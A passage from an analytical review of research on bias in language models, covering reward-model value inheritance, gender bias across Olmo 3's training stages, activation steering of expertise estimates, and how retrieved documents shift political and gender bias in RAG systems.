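*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides the best evidence that a reward model can take its preferences from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about love and relationships.

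The same difference appeared in the underlying base models. To see whether training could remove it, the team trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised. About 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Another pair of reward models, trained with a different method on more than 630,000 pairs, still had a large gap.

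Christian and colleagues also explain how a base model can affect the finished assistant twice. In standard reinforcement learning with a reward model, the ideal result is

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where p_base is the base model's probability of answer y, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model gives a liberal answer a probability of 60 per cent and a conservative one 40 per cent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the liberal answer scores 0.5 higher and β is 1, the odds become 1.5 × 1.65 = 2.47 to 1, or 71 per cent. A reward model built from the same base may score the liberal answer higher because of the same original lean.

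This supports the inheritance explanation but doesn't prove it for politics. The study measured preferences for words about achievement and relationships, not political leanings. It also examined differences between base models, whereas Fulay and colleagues found that nearly all their models leaned in the same direction.

Elle (2025) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Reward Model Perspectives*. She used seven reward models to score the answer options for 493 Pew opinion survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched the answers of people from the South with less formal education. One of the seven was UltraRM, which Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left.

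The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Fulay and colleagues measured which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Elle measured how closely a whole distribution of answers resembled a group's. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal, so it will resemble groups whose members disagree widely, whatever their politics. The poor match with groups at the ideological extremes is consistent with this explanation, which Elle did not test.

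All these experiments concern separate reward models. Olmo 3's preference training used DPO, which learns directly from the preference pairs and which Fulay and colleagues did not examine. The political lean of Olmo 3's preference data could still affect the model, but the experiments do not show by how much.

### Gender across the training stages

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed Olmo 3 7B from the base model through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree. In half the experiment, the prompt did not mention the person's gender, and another language model inferred the main character's gender in each of the resulting 9,600 stories. That second model was right 90.5 per cent of the time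 when tested on stories whose prompts had stated the gender.

They report the change as odds ratios. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. With an odds ratio of k, a share p of women in the base model becomes

p_new = kp / (1 − p + kp).

The effect on the share of women depends on where an occupation starts:

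| Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| 50.0% | 69.8% | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| 85.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% | 94.7% |

An occupation with almost no women still has very few after its odds have tripled, while one that starts at 50 per cent gains about 26 percentage points. The order of occupations stays the same, as in the invented example of carpenters, lawyers and nurses.

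The researchers' statistical model produces that result automatically because it uses one multiplier for all 15 occupations. The stories themselves are better evidence. In them, carpenters and mechanics were the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. After post-training, workers in heavily male occupations were still the least likely to be portrayed as women.

Most of the increase came at fine-tuning, but part of it may be due to a change in prompts. The base model received the beginning of a first-person description to continue, while the later versions all received a request for a story. Among these later versions, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 (3.14 / 2.31) between fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals overlap considerably (1.72 to 3.11 after fine-tuning, 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning), so the evidence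 for a steady rise after fine-tuning is weak.

The surplus of women also began before post-training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered, women made up a larger share of the base model's characters than of the American workforce. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* had attributed the surplus in finished models to post-training, but for Olmo 3, post-training seems to have enlarged an existing surplus.

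### Searching the data for the cause

Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning data. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", were only 7.7 per cent more common than words for men, which is far too small a difference to explain odds that more than doubled. Most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, which should push the model in the opposite direction.

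Total word counts may not explain why Olmo 3 tends to invent female characters. A model could learn to do this from a small number of stories in which the request left the gender open, even if millions of other examples mentioned more men. Olmo 3 may also have learned the tendency from the language models that wrote many of its example answers. Researchers could test this by counting only the invented characters in the fine-tuning data, or by removing those stories and training again.

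The link between data and output was much clearer in an earlier model of the same family. In *How far can bias go?* (2024), Thaler and colleagues traced associations between gender and occupation from a sample of Dolma, the corpus used to train the original Olmo 7B, to the model's output. The proportions of men and women in the base model's output correlated strongly with those in the corpus, but women were even less represented in the output than in the corpus for every occupation. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, instruction tuning reduced this gap without removing the stereotypes.

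The original Olmo base model underrepresented women relative to its training data, while the Olmo 3 base model overrepresented them relative to the workforce. The results come from different tasks and baselines, so they do not show that the newer model's training data favours women.

Post-training seems to change stereotyping less than it changes the overall share of women. Yahia and colleagues found that Olmo 2 1B favoured the stereotyped sentence in 64.7 per cent of gender-related pairs after fine-tuning, 65.9 per cent after preference training and about 65 per cent throughout the reinforcement learning they tracked. Olmo 2 1B is a different and much smaller model than Olmo 3 7B, but the result fits the pattern in which the female share grows while the jobs associated with women change little.

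Post-training also affected stories in which the prompt stated the character's gender. Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories' vectors to measure how much their content varied. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied, depending on the stage. Stories about women became 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, but the increase was not statistically significant at the later stages.

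The finished model invents women more often, but when it is told the gender, its stories about women have gained much less variety than its stories about men. A test that only counted women would miss this difference. Post-training also made the tone less positive for both genders, though the change was smaller for women.

### Associations inside the model

A model might treat men and women alike in its answers and still process them differently. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token.

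The researchers first looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to expertise. They gave each model a set of expert statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and a set of novice statements, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations for each set at a middle layer, then subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get the expertise vector, e.

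To estimate how competent the model takes a user to be, they measured how far the activations h at the end of the prompt extend in that direction:

E = (h · e) / ‖e‖.

With only two numbers instead of thousands, e might be (3, 4), which has length 5, and h might be (2, 1). The score is then (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

A high score could merely accompany expert language without affecting the model's behaviour. Fuentes and Mueller therefore used steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running:

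h_new = h + αe.

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the user as an expert, and a negative one towards treating the user as a novice. In the example, an α of 0.5 changes h to (3.5, 3) and raises the score from 2 to 4.5. If the model's answers change as well, the direction has a causal effect.

Steering did change the answers. When the models answered work-related questions, a push towards expertise generally produced more complex language and a push away from it produced simpler language. The same vector also affected whether the models would hire candidates for an IT job, based on 111 résumés:

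| Model | Hired when steered towards novice | Hired without steering | Hired when steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The vector may not represent exactly the same thing in each model. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher expertise scores than rejected ones, but in Llama the rejected candidates often scored higher.

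Fuentes and Mueller then changed only a detail that should not matter, such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", and compared the expertise scores. The paper's abstract lists gender among the attributes that affect a model's internal estimate even when its behaviour shows no gap, but the detailed results are weaker. Averaged over 20 professions, the scores for men and women did not differ significantly. In the hiring test, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly by gender. For example, Gemma 2 9B's average scores were 67.22 for white women and 67.28 for white men.

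The evidence for a hidden gender difference comes from particular professions, where the gaps varied in size and direction between models. Twenty professions and three models give 60 comparisons, about three of which would appear significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The experiment shows that an internal estimate of competence can influence hiring decisions, but it provides only tentative evidence that gender affects that estimate.

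The results were clearer for income. Users' descriptions of themselves as high-income or low-income affected both the internal scores and the complexity of the answers. Fuentes and Mueller compared base and instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left most demographic groups in the same order. However, the difference in complexity between answers to richer and poorer users appeared only after instruction tuning.

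## What one retrieved document does to a biased model

A single retrieved document can override much of the political leaning a model acquired in training. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B chose the liberal answer about nine times in ten without a document and about three times in four with one. The latter was close to the balance of the documents, which also leaned liberal. The models' tendency to name men hardly changed.

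### The two sets of questions

GPT-4o wrote the gender questions, which are about public figures in fields from astronomy to dance. The researchers kept only those that either a man or a woman could suitably answer by name. The resulting set, GenderBias-QA, has 172 questions for retraining embedders and 145, on different topics, for testing. When a model answers with a name, GPT-4o-mini labels it male or female.

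The political set, PoliticBias-QA, has 600 training and 200 test questions. It reuses the paired left- and right-leaning statements that Fulay and colleagues generated for their study of reward models. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a question that both statements could answer. One question is how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The liberal answer is that an increase will improve living standards for low-income workers, and the conservative answer is that it will lead to job losses and hinder small businesses. The researchers labelled the two answers A and B in random order.

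A small embedder called GTE-base found the one document nearest to each question. For gender questions it searched Wikipedia passages, and for political questions it searched PolNLI, a collection of political texts from social media, news articles and congressional newsletters.

Kim and colleagues give examples in which the retrieved document changed the model's answer. Asked who led a movement for civil rights and social justice, Llama 405B named Martin Luther King Jr. when the embedder had retrieved a passage about him. A version of the embedder retrained to favour women retrieved a passage about Rosa Parks instead, and the model named Parks. Asked about the government's role in renewable energy, Llama 8B chose public investment when given a document in favour of it, and the free market when given a Republican text praising free markets. Gemma 9B chose public investment even when given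 the same Republican text.

### Scores with and without a document

The table gives the bias scores of all six models. Negative scores indicate a liberal bias on politics and a male bias on gender. The retrieved documents scored −0.43 on politics and −0.25 on gender.

| Model | Politics, alone | Politics, with a document | Gender, alone | Gender, with a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.62 |
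| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.51 | −0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | −0.67 | −0.66 |

On politics, every model moved towards the documents' score. The four strongly liberal models shifted 0.29 to 0.39 towards the centre. The two Gemma models started to the right of the documents and moved left, although Gemma 27B moved so little that chance could explain it. Whether retrieval makes a system more or less neutral therefore depends on the model's initial score and the documents' score.

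The gender scores are harder to explain. All six models named men more often than the documents featured them, so a pull towards the documents should have reduced the skew. The skew fell slightly in three models and rose in the other three. The largest increase, in Llama 8B, equals about seven of the 145 answers changing from a woman to a man. Kim and colleagues conclude that knowing the separate scores of the model and the documents is not enough to predict whether combining them will strengthen or weaken a bias.

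### The linear relation

To describe how the parts combine, Kim and colleagues propose the formula

R = sE + L + e.

R is the system bias (of the model answering with documents), E is the retrieval bias (of the documents), and L is the model bias (of the model alone).

The multiplier s is the sensitivity, which measures how much the system bias changes when the retrieval bias changes by one unit. If s is 1, documents that are 0.2 more conservative make the answers 0.2 more conservative. If s is 0, the documents' politics don't affect the answers. The remainder, e, covers anything else about the documents that affects the answers, such as their quality or relevance.

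Testing the formula requires many values of E with the same model, corpus and questions. For each task, Kim and colleagues retrained GTE-base in 60 ways and picked 20 versions spread evenly across the range of bias. They connected these to the six models, making 240 systems across the two tasks. In every model, system bias rose roughly linearly with retrieval bias.

A line crosses zero at the retrieval bias that would produce balanced answers. For gender, this bias was between +0.32 and +0.38 in all six models, so the documents had to favour women for the answers to be balanced. For politics, it ranged from −0.22 for Gemma 27B to +0.53 for Mistral.

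### A worked example

The crossing point and the result for the original embedder are enough for an estimate of the sensitivity. For Llama 405B on politics, a retrieval bias of −0.43 gave a system bias of −0.47, and the line crosses zero at a retrieval bias of +0.04. The slope between these two points is

s = (0 − (−0.47)) / (0.04 − (−0.43)) = 0.47 / 0.47 = 1.0.

With perfectly balanced documents (E = 0), the line gives a system bias of about −0.04. The model's own bias was −0.81, so the remainder has to be −0.04 − (−0.81) = +0.77 to make the formula work. The same calculation for the other models gives:

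| Model | Retrieval bias that balances the answers | Estimated sensitivity | System bias with balanced documents | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 | +0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.43 | 0.29 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.22 | 0.10 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 | +0.52 |

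Only the first column comes directly from Kim and colleagues. The other figures are approximate reconstructions from two points, not the slopes of lines fitted to all 20 embedders. With 200 questions, chance alone could move a score of −0.47 by about 0.12 in either direction. If the crossing point stayed the same, the sensitivity of Llama 405B could then be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25.

The ranking of the models by sensitivity is more reliable than the exact values. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues describe the Llama models as more sensitive to political documents than the Gemma models, and Gemma 27B as almost unaffected by them. When they changed the question's vector instead of retraining the embedder, Llama 405B was again more sensitive than the two smaller Llama models. Tests with a second embedder and different corpora also produced straight lines, but with somewhat different slopes.

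An earlier draft by Kim and colleagues used Wikipedia passages for the political questions as well. The same two-point calculation on the draft's figures gives 0.86 for Llama 405B, 0.62 for Mistral and 0.19 for Gemma 27B. These values differ from those in the table by up to 0.14, but the order of the three models is the same.

Labelling errors by the AI judge could make all the slopes look steeper than they are. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the retrieved documents and often disagreed with human readers about political texts. Random mistakes in both directions pull the measured retrieval bias towards zero. Suppose the true retrieval bias of the 20 embedders ran from −0.8 to +0.8, but the judge's labels gave a range of −0.6 to +0.6. The answers would change by the same amount over a shorter range, so a true sensitivity of 0.75 would appear as 1.0.

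In *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) also object that a commercial model used as a judge may have its own biases. A judge that missed conservative texts more often than liberal ones would shift the whole line sideways and put the crossing point in the wrong place.

### Why the leaning does not simply add up

The large remainder suggests that the formula, read as a sum, describes the political results poorly. Without a remainder, Llama 405B would have scored 1.0 × (−0.43) − 0.81 = −1.24 with the original embedder, which is below the lowest possible score. In all four liberal models, the remainder cancels between 65 and 95 per cent of the model's own bias, an effect too large and consistent to be noise.

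A weighted average fits better:

R = sE + (1 − s)L.

In this version, the documents have weight s in the answers and the model's own leaning has the remaining weight, so the leaning has no effect in a model that follows its documents completely. With balanced documents, the formula predicts −0.34 for Llama 8B and −0.37 for Mistral, compared with reconstructed values of −0.24 and −0.29. For the other four models, the prediction is within 0.04 of the reconstructed value. Kim and colleagues did not propose this version, and six reconstructed lines are too few to establish it, but it accounts for most of the remainder.

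If it is right, a model's strong leaning without documents does not necessarily persist when the model is given some. Without documents, Llama 70B was the most liberal of the six models, at −0.89. With balanced documents, its estimated score is −0.10, closer to neutral than that of Llama 8B or Mistral, which had milder leanings to begin with. A political test of a chatbot with search switched off could therefore be a poor guide to its answers with search on.

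The weighted average does not fit the gender results. The same two-point method gives a sensitivity on gender between 0.83 and 1.12, so if the weighted average held, the model's own skew would have almost no influence. But with balanced documents, the estimated system bias is still between −0.30 and −0.40. The estimate for Llama 405B is −0.36, which would mean that about 68 per cent of the names are men's.

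The way the judge scored passages may be responsible. A Wikipedia passage scores 0 if it mentions no person, and also if it mentions both a man and a woman. When the passage mentions nobody, the model has to find a name on its own, and its usual preference for men returns. When the passage mentions both, the model may take the man's name. If, to use an invented figure, 60 per cent of passages mentioned nobody and Llama 405B named men as often as it does without retrieved documents (−0.57), those passages would contribute −0.34 to the total, nearly the whole amount. The published scores do not separate the two kinds of passage, so they cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

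### Instructions, letters and model size

Part of the political effect may come from the prompt. The instruction was to choose the best answer when there was no document, and to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when there was one. The shift from −0.81 to −0.47 therefore followed two changes, the addition of a document and an instruction to use it.

This problem does not affect the slopes, because all 20 embedders ran with the same prompt. But a sensitivity of 1.0 is weaker evidence of influence when the prompt tells the model to go by the text, because a model can then pick the free-market answer just by understanding the text and following the instruction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt could change the sensitivity, but they did not measure by how much.

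The gender prompt did not tell the models to use the documents, but they followed them at least as closely as in the political task. Models evidently don't need that instruction when the task is to come up with a name. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to post-training, which they say has not covered the names of public figures. A simpler explanation is that a passage about Rosa Parks contains a ready-made answer to the question, while a political text may not address either of the two statements the model has to choose between.

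Kim and colleagues suggest that Llama 405B follows documents more closely than Llama 8B because larger models are better at following instructions and the context that comes with them. This explanation fits the Llama results but not those of Gemma 27B, which hardly responded to political documents despite having more than three times as many parameters as Llama 8B.

They attribute Gemma's low sensitivity to a centrist tendency that earlier research had found, but their scores cannot rule out that Gemma nearly always picked the letter A. The liberal answer was A about half the time, so a model that did this would also score close to zero, whatever document it was given.

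Sensitivity and bias are separate properties. Mistral had a strong leaning and moderate sensitivity. Qwen 2 7B, one of four additional models in the appendix, had a strong liberal leaning and very low sensitivity, so no embedder in the experiment could balance its answers. For a model like that, a test without documents still indicates well how it will answer with them.

### Changing the corpus

The experiment with 20 embedders kept the corpus the same. To test the corpus's effect, Kim and colleagues built two small collections. They took the 100 passages nearest to each test question and kept equal numbers from each side. One collection had 176 passages about men and 176 about women, and the other had 1,282 liberal and 1,282 conservative texts. They then varied the proportions and measured Llama 405B's answers.

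They repeated this with three embedders: the original, one that produced balanced answers from the balanced corpus, and one retrained so heavily that it retrieved far too many passages about women or conservative views. With the first two, the system's bias rose linearly as the corpus shifted towards women or conservative views. With the third, the relation was not linear. An embedder that strongly prefers conservative texts can probably find one for most questions even when they are scarce, so the proportions matter little until there are almost none left.

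When the mix of documents shifted slightly from an even split, the balanced embedder still kept the answers close to neutral. This finding is useful for systems whose documents change a little from week to week. It is less informative about replacing one corpus with another, because both collections contained only passages that matched the test questions well, and the researchers tested only one language model.

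The result also means that whoever chooses the documents can change a system's political balance without changing the model. An organisation that adds a large archive of party newsletters to its documents may shift the answers as much as it would by replacing the model.

### A second set of experiments

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues tested the linear relation without retraining any embedder. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *ReFaRAG*, kept liberal and conservative documents in separate collections and chose at random which collection to use for each question. If m is the probability of choosing the conservative collection, the expected retrieval bias is

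E = 2m − 1,

so a probability of 0.7 gives +0.4. This removes the worry that a retrained embedder might also retrieve worse documents. The team again found a roughly straight line between retrieval bias and system bias.

A later test by Zhao and colleagues covers both politics and gender, with some of the same models. For gender, the model chose between two people who both fitted the question, such as Plato and the philosopher Susanne Langer. The retrieved documents scored −0.12 on politics and −0.80 on gender. The table shows each model's bias scores, with the share of questions it refused to answer in brackets.

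| Model | Politics, alone | Politics, with a document | Gender, alone | Gender, with a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 (0%) | −0.30 (0%) | −0.07 (0%) | −0.80 (0%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 (89%) | −0.17 (15.5%) | −0.03 (96.8%) | −0.67 (14.5%) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 (65.5%) | −0.32 (0%) | 0.00 (100%) | −0.78 (0.9%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 (0%) | −0.32 (0%) | −0.26 (0%) | −0.79 (0%) |

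The political scores of Llama and Qwen moved most of the way towards the documents, as in Kim and colleagues' work. Llama 8B's score moved from −0.72 to −0.30 with documents at −0.12, which implies a sensitivity of 0.70 under the weighted average. This is reasonably close to the 0.60 from the other experiment, which used different documents and questions.

Retrieval appears to have made Gemma and Mistral more liberal, but refusals distort the comparison. On the political questions each model answered, both leanings weakened when a document was added, with Gemma's score moving from about −0.91 to −0.20 and Mistral's from about −0.65 to −0.32. The Gemma comparison is rough because the model answered only about 22 of the 200 questions without a document, and those may not have been typical.

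Mistral refused every gender question when it had no document, but almost none when it had one. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that even a simple retrieval system can weaken a model's safeguards. The document may also have given the model a legitimate reason to choose.

When tested for gender bias without documents, Llama 8B chose men and women almost equally, but with documents its choices skewed male exactly as much as the documents did. Kim and colleagues had found a strong male skew in the same model without documents, so the bias evidently differs between choosing from two names and coming up with one. As in the political tests, the prompt told the model to answer from the context. If the retrieved biography described one of the two candidates, the model would naturally pick that person, and the skew came entirely from the retrieval.

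### Conflicts over facts and conflicts over emphasis

A larger body of research examines what models do when a document contradicts something they learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. They usually take a question and a document that contains the right answer, then replace every mention of that answer with a different one, as in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For example, they might change a passage on the Eiffel Tower to place it in Rome, then check whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris".

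When a document conflicts with what a model learned in training, a test can count the false answer as correct. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) scores a model as accurate when it gives the false answer substituted into the document, because the aim is to make models use their documents. In practice, the document is often right and the model wrong or out of date.

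Real documents also often contradict models' answers. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared models' unaided answers with real documents on the same questions. Llama 2 7B's answers conflicted with the documents for 54 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, the Wikipedia-based set that Kim and colleagues used as their gender corpus, and for 82 per cent of questions about news articles. Answers from Mixtral, a larger model, conflicted less often, at 39 and 78 per cent.

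Studies disagree about whether models usually follow the retrieved document or what they learned in training. According to *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), several studies found that models may follow the document, depending on its relevance, its length and the amount of evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse whenever they had to contradict what they had learned, except in tasks that required no knowledge. When the task was to answer from learned knowledge alone, models ignored implausible documents more easily than plausible ones.

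Kim and colleagues use "bias conflict" for cases where the model and the document have different biases but are both factually correct. King and Parks are both good answers to the question about civil rights, so a model loses no accuracy by following the document. However, *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) points out that an answer can have full factual support in its sources and still amplify their selective framing. Models probably resist a true alternative less than a false one, and the high sensitivity on gender is consistent with that.

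A model may answer with a name that appears in a retrieved document even when the document doesn't support that answer. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the change and still gave the name in the passage. If the same happens with questions about public figures, a man's name appearing in the document could be enough to determine the answer.

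The idea of a conflict between two truths fits the political questions less well. Some of the statements express values, such as the claim that the free market should determine energy sources. Others are predictions, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage will cost jobs, and the evidence may favour one side. When a model keeps its answer despite a contrary document, the cause may be a political leaning or factual knowledge. The bias score counts both in the same way, so greater sensitivity to documents is not always better.

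It is unclear how far these results apply to current products. Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested only language models from 2024 or earlier, and required them to answer with a letter or a name. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs can report a document's argument without adopting it, which neither test allowed. It also usually has more than one document. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that when passages suggest conflicting answers, models tend to give the one that matches what they learned in training. A leaning that a single document displaces could therefore return when the documents disagree.

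## What happens when several documents are retrieved

Most RAG systems retrieve several documents for each question, so the answer depends partly on the order of the documents and on which facts the model repeats. When models had articles from both political sides, they did not simply favour the liberal ones. Whether retrieval increased stereotyping depended largely on the documents' content. Chatbots that search the web favour left-leaning news outlets, but the search engines and the supply of news may partly explain this.

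### From one document to five

Zhao and colleagues gave four open models one, two, three or five documents per question. These are the resulting bias scores, where negative means liberal on politics and male on gender:

| Model | Task | 1 document | 2 documents | 3 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Politics | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Politics | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
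| Mistral 7B | Politics | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Politics | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gender | −0.67 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gender | −0.79 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.48 |

On politics, only Qwen's score changed much. With three documents it was −0.47, partway back to the −0.80 it had without any. This would be expected if a model falls back on its own leaning when documents disagree. But scores based on 200 questions are imprecise, and Llama's score did not move back in this way.

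Every model's gender score moved towards zero as documents were added. The extra documents may have been more balanced than the first one, because the top-ranked biographies were more heavily male than the collection as a whole. But Gemma's improvement came entirely from refusals, which rose from 14.5 to 53.6 per cent of the questions. Among the questions it answered, its score moved away from zero, from −0.79 with one document to −0.90 with five.

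### How much each position counts

To measure the effect of order, Zhao and colleagues controlled the documents rank by rank. As in their single-document tests, they drew at random from separate collections for the two sides, but now they set the probabilities for each position. With two documents, for example, they tried six levels of bias in each position, which makes 36 combinations, and ran the full set of questions on each. They then fitted this formula:

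R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + e.

R (system bias), L (model bias) and e (the remainder) are the same as in Kim and colleagues' single-document formula, and the fit combines L and e into one constant. k is the number of documents, Eₚ is the average retrieval bias in position p over all questions, and the weight wₚ is the model's sensitivity to that position.

Suppose a model reads three documents with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and has a constant of −0.15 (all invented numbers). If the first document is always conservative and the other two are always liberal, the system bias is

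0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.15 = −0.05.

If the conservative document comes last instead, it is

0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 − 0.15 = −0.65.

In both cases, the model receives two liberal documents and one conservative one, but its answers are nearly balanced in the first case and strongly liberal in the second. The number of documents on each side therefore doesn't explain the difference.

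How much weight the models gave each document position varied by model and topic. On politics, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, Mistral on both early and late ones, and Qwen on all positions fairly evenly. On gender, Llama favoured the early positions, but Qwen gave more weight to later ones. Each position counted for less as the number of documents grew. On a second set of political questions, the exact weights changed, but the pattern across positions stayed largely the same.

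In the gender tests with five documents, some positions had negative weights, meaning that a biography of a woman in that position made the model slightly more likely to choose a man. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting text may be responsible. A weight whose true value is close to zero can also come out negative by chance.

The formula predicted the bias of combinations left out of the fit in 17 of 24 settings (four models, two topics, and two, three or five documents). The paper does not list the other seven, but a practical test gives an idea of where the formula goes wrong. The researchers used it to pick documents that should bring the system bias to between −0.1 and +0.1. The measured score fell outside that range in seven settings, which may or may not be the same seven:

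- Gemma on politics, with two, three and five documents
- Qwen on politics, with two documents
- Llama, Gemma and Mistral on gender, with five documents

Six of these scores were outside the range by less than 0.06, which chance could explain. The clear failure was Gemma on gender, at −0.25. Gemma refused many questions, and the formula has no term for refusals.

The formula also assumes that a document's effect does not depend on what the others contain. It therefore cannot describe a model whose answers are unaffected by one conservative text among several liberal ones but change when there are two.

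### Which facts reach the answer

In those tests, the model only had to pick one of two answers. A chatbot that writes a paragraph based on several articles also has to decide which facts to include. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* examines this choice with PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question comes with three short articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The labels come from AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets. One question is how Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina election.

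The researchers kept only questions that each article could answer on its own. GPT-4o-mini then answered every question from one article at a time, and another model split these answers into about 71,400 single facts. About 47,000 of them appeared on more than one side. The rest appeared on only one side, and the researchers' system classified about 19,200 of these as neutral and 5,200 as slanted. A fact, even a true one, is slanted if including or stressing it could sway the reader's interpretation.

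Human judges labelled 594 of the one-sided facts. They all considered "Netanyahu is 70 years old" neutral and "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" slanted. The second statement is closer to an opinion stated as fact than to a true fact chosen for effect, so the "slanted" label covers loaded claims as well as selective ones.

The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic labels matched the judges' majority about as well, at 0.45. A slightly lower threshold would have labeled 1,731 more facts as slanted, an increase of about a third. The exact rates are therefore less meaningful than comparisons between models.

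PoliFrameQA uses three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all neutral facts, including those that several sides reported, that the answer repeats.
- BiasRatio is the share of the answer's own facts that are slanted.
- SBias is the share of one side's slanted facts that the answer repeats, with a separate figure for each side.

Suppose the articles on an event contain 20 neutral facts and five slanted ones: two from the left, one from the centre and two from the right. A model writes an answer with 15 facts. Ten match neutral facts, one matches a slanted fact from the left, two match slanted facts from the right, and two match nothing in the articles. Coverage is 10/20 = 50 per cent and BiasRatio is 3/15 = 20 per cent. SBias is 1/2 = 50 per cent for the left, 0/1 = 0 per cent for the centre and 2/2 = 100 per cent for the right.

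The measures need to be read together because a model can reduce its BiasRatio by writing less. In the main test, Llama 2 7B had both the lowest BiasRatio (7.6 per cent) and the lowest Coverage (47.6 per cent).

### No clear favourite

The main test compared four open-weight models and excluded GPT-4o-mini because it had written the reference answers. The four models repeated between 48 and 61 per cent of the slanted facts from each side. All four repeated right-slanted facts more often than centrist ones, but the gaps were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. Llama 2 7B had the largest gap, with an interval from −1.3 to +7.5 points.

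Four gaps in the same direction are also weak evidence. Four independent results would all point the same way by chance one time in eight, and these results are not independent because the models answered the same questions.

The gaps also changed when the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions. On those questions, DeepSeek 7B's gap was +11.0 points in the original run, then −10.1 and −6.1 in two further runs. Such swings are unsurprising because each side averaged only 0.9 slanted facts per question, so repeating or omitting one fact can move a side's score on a question between zero and 100 per cent.

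A further comparison used 500 of the questions and included newer and larger models. The table shows the percentage of each kind of fact that the answers repeated.

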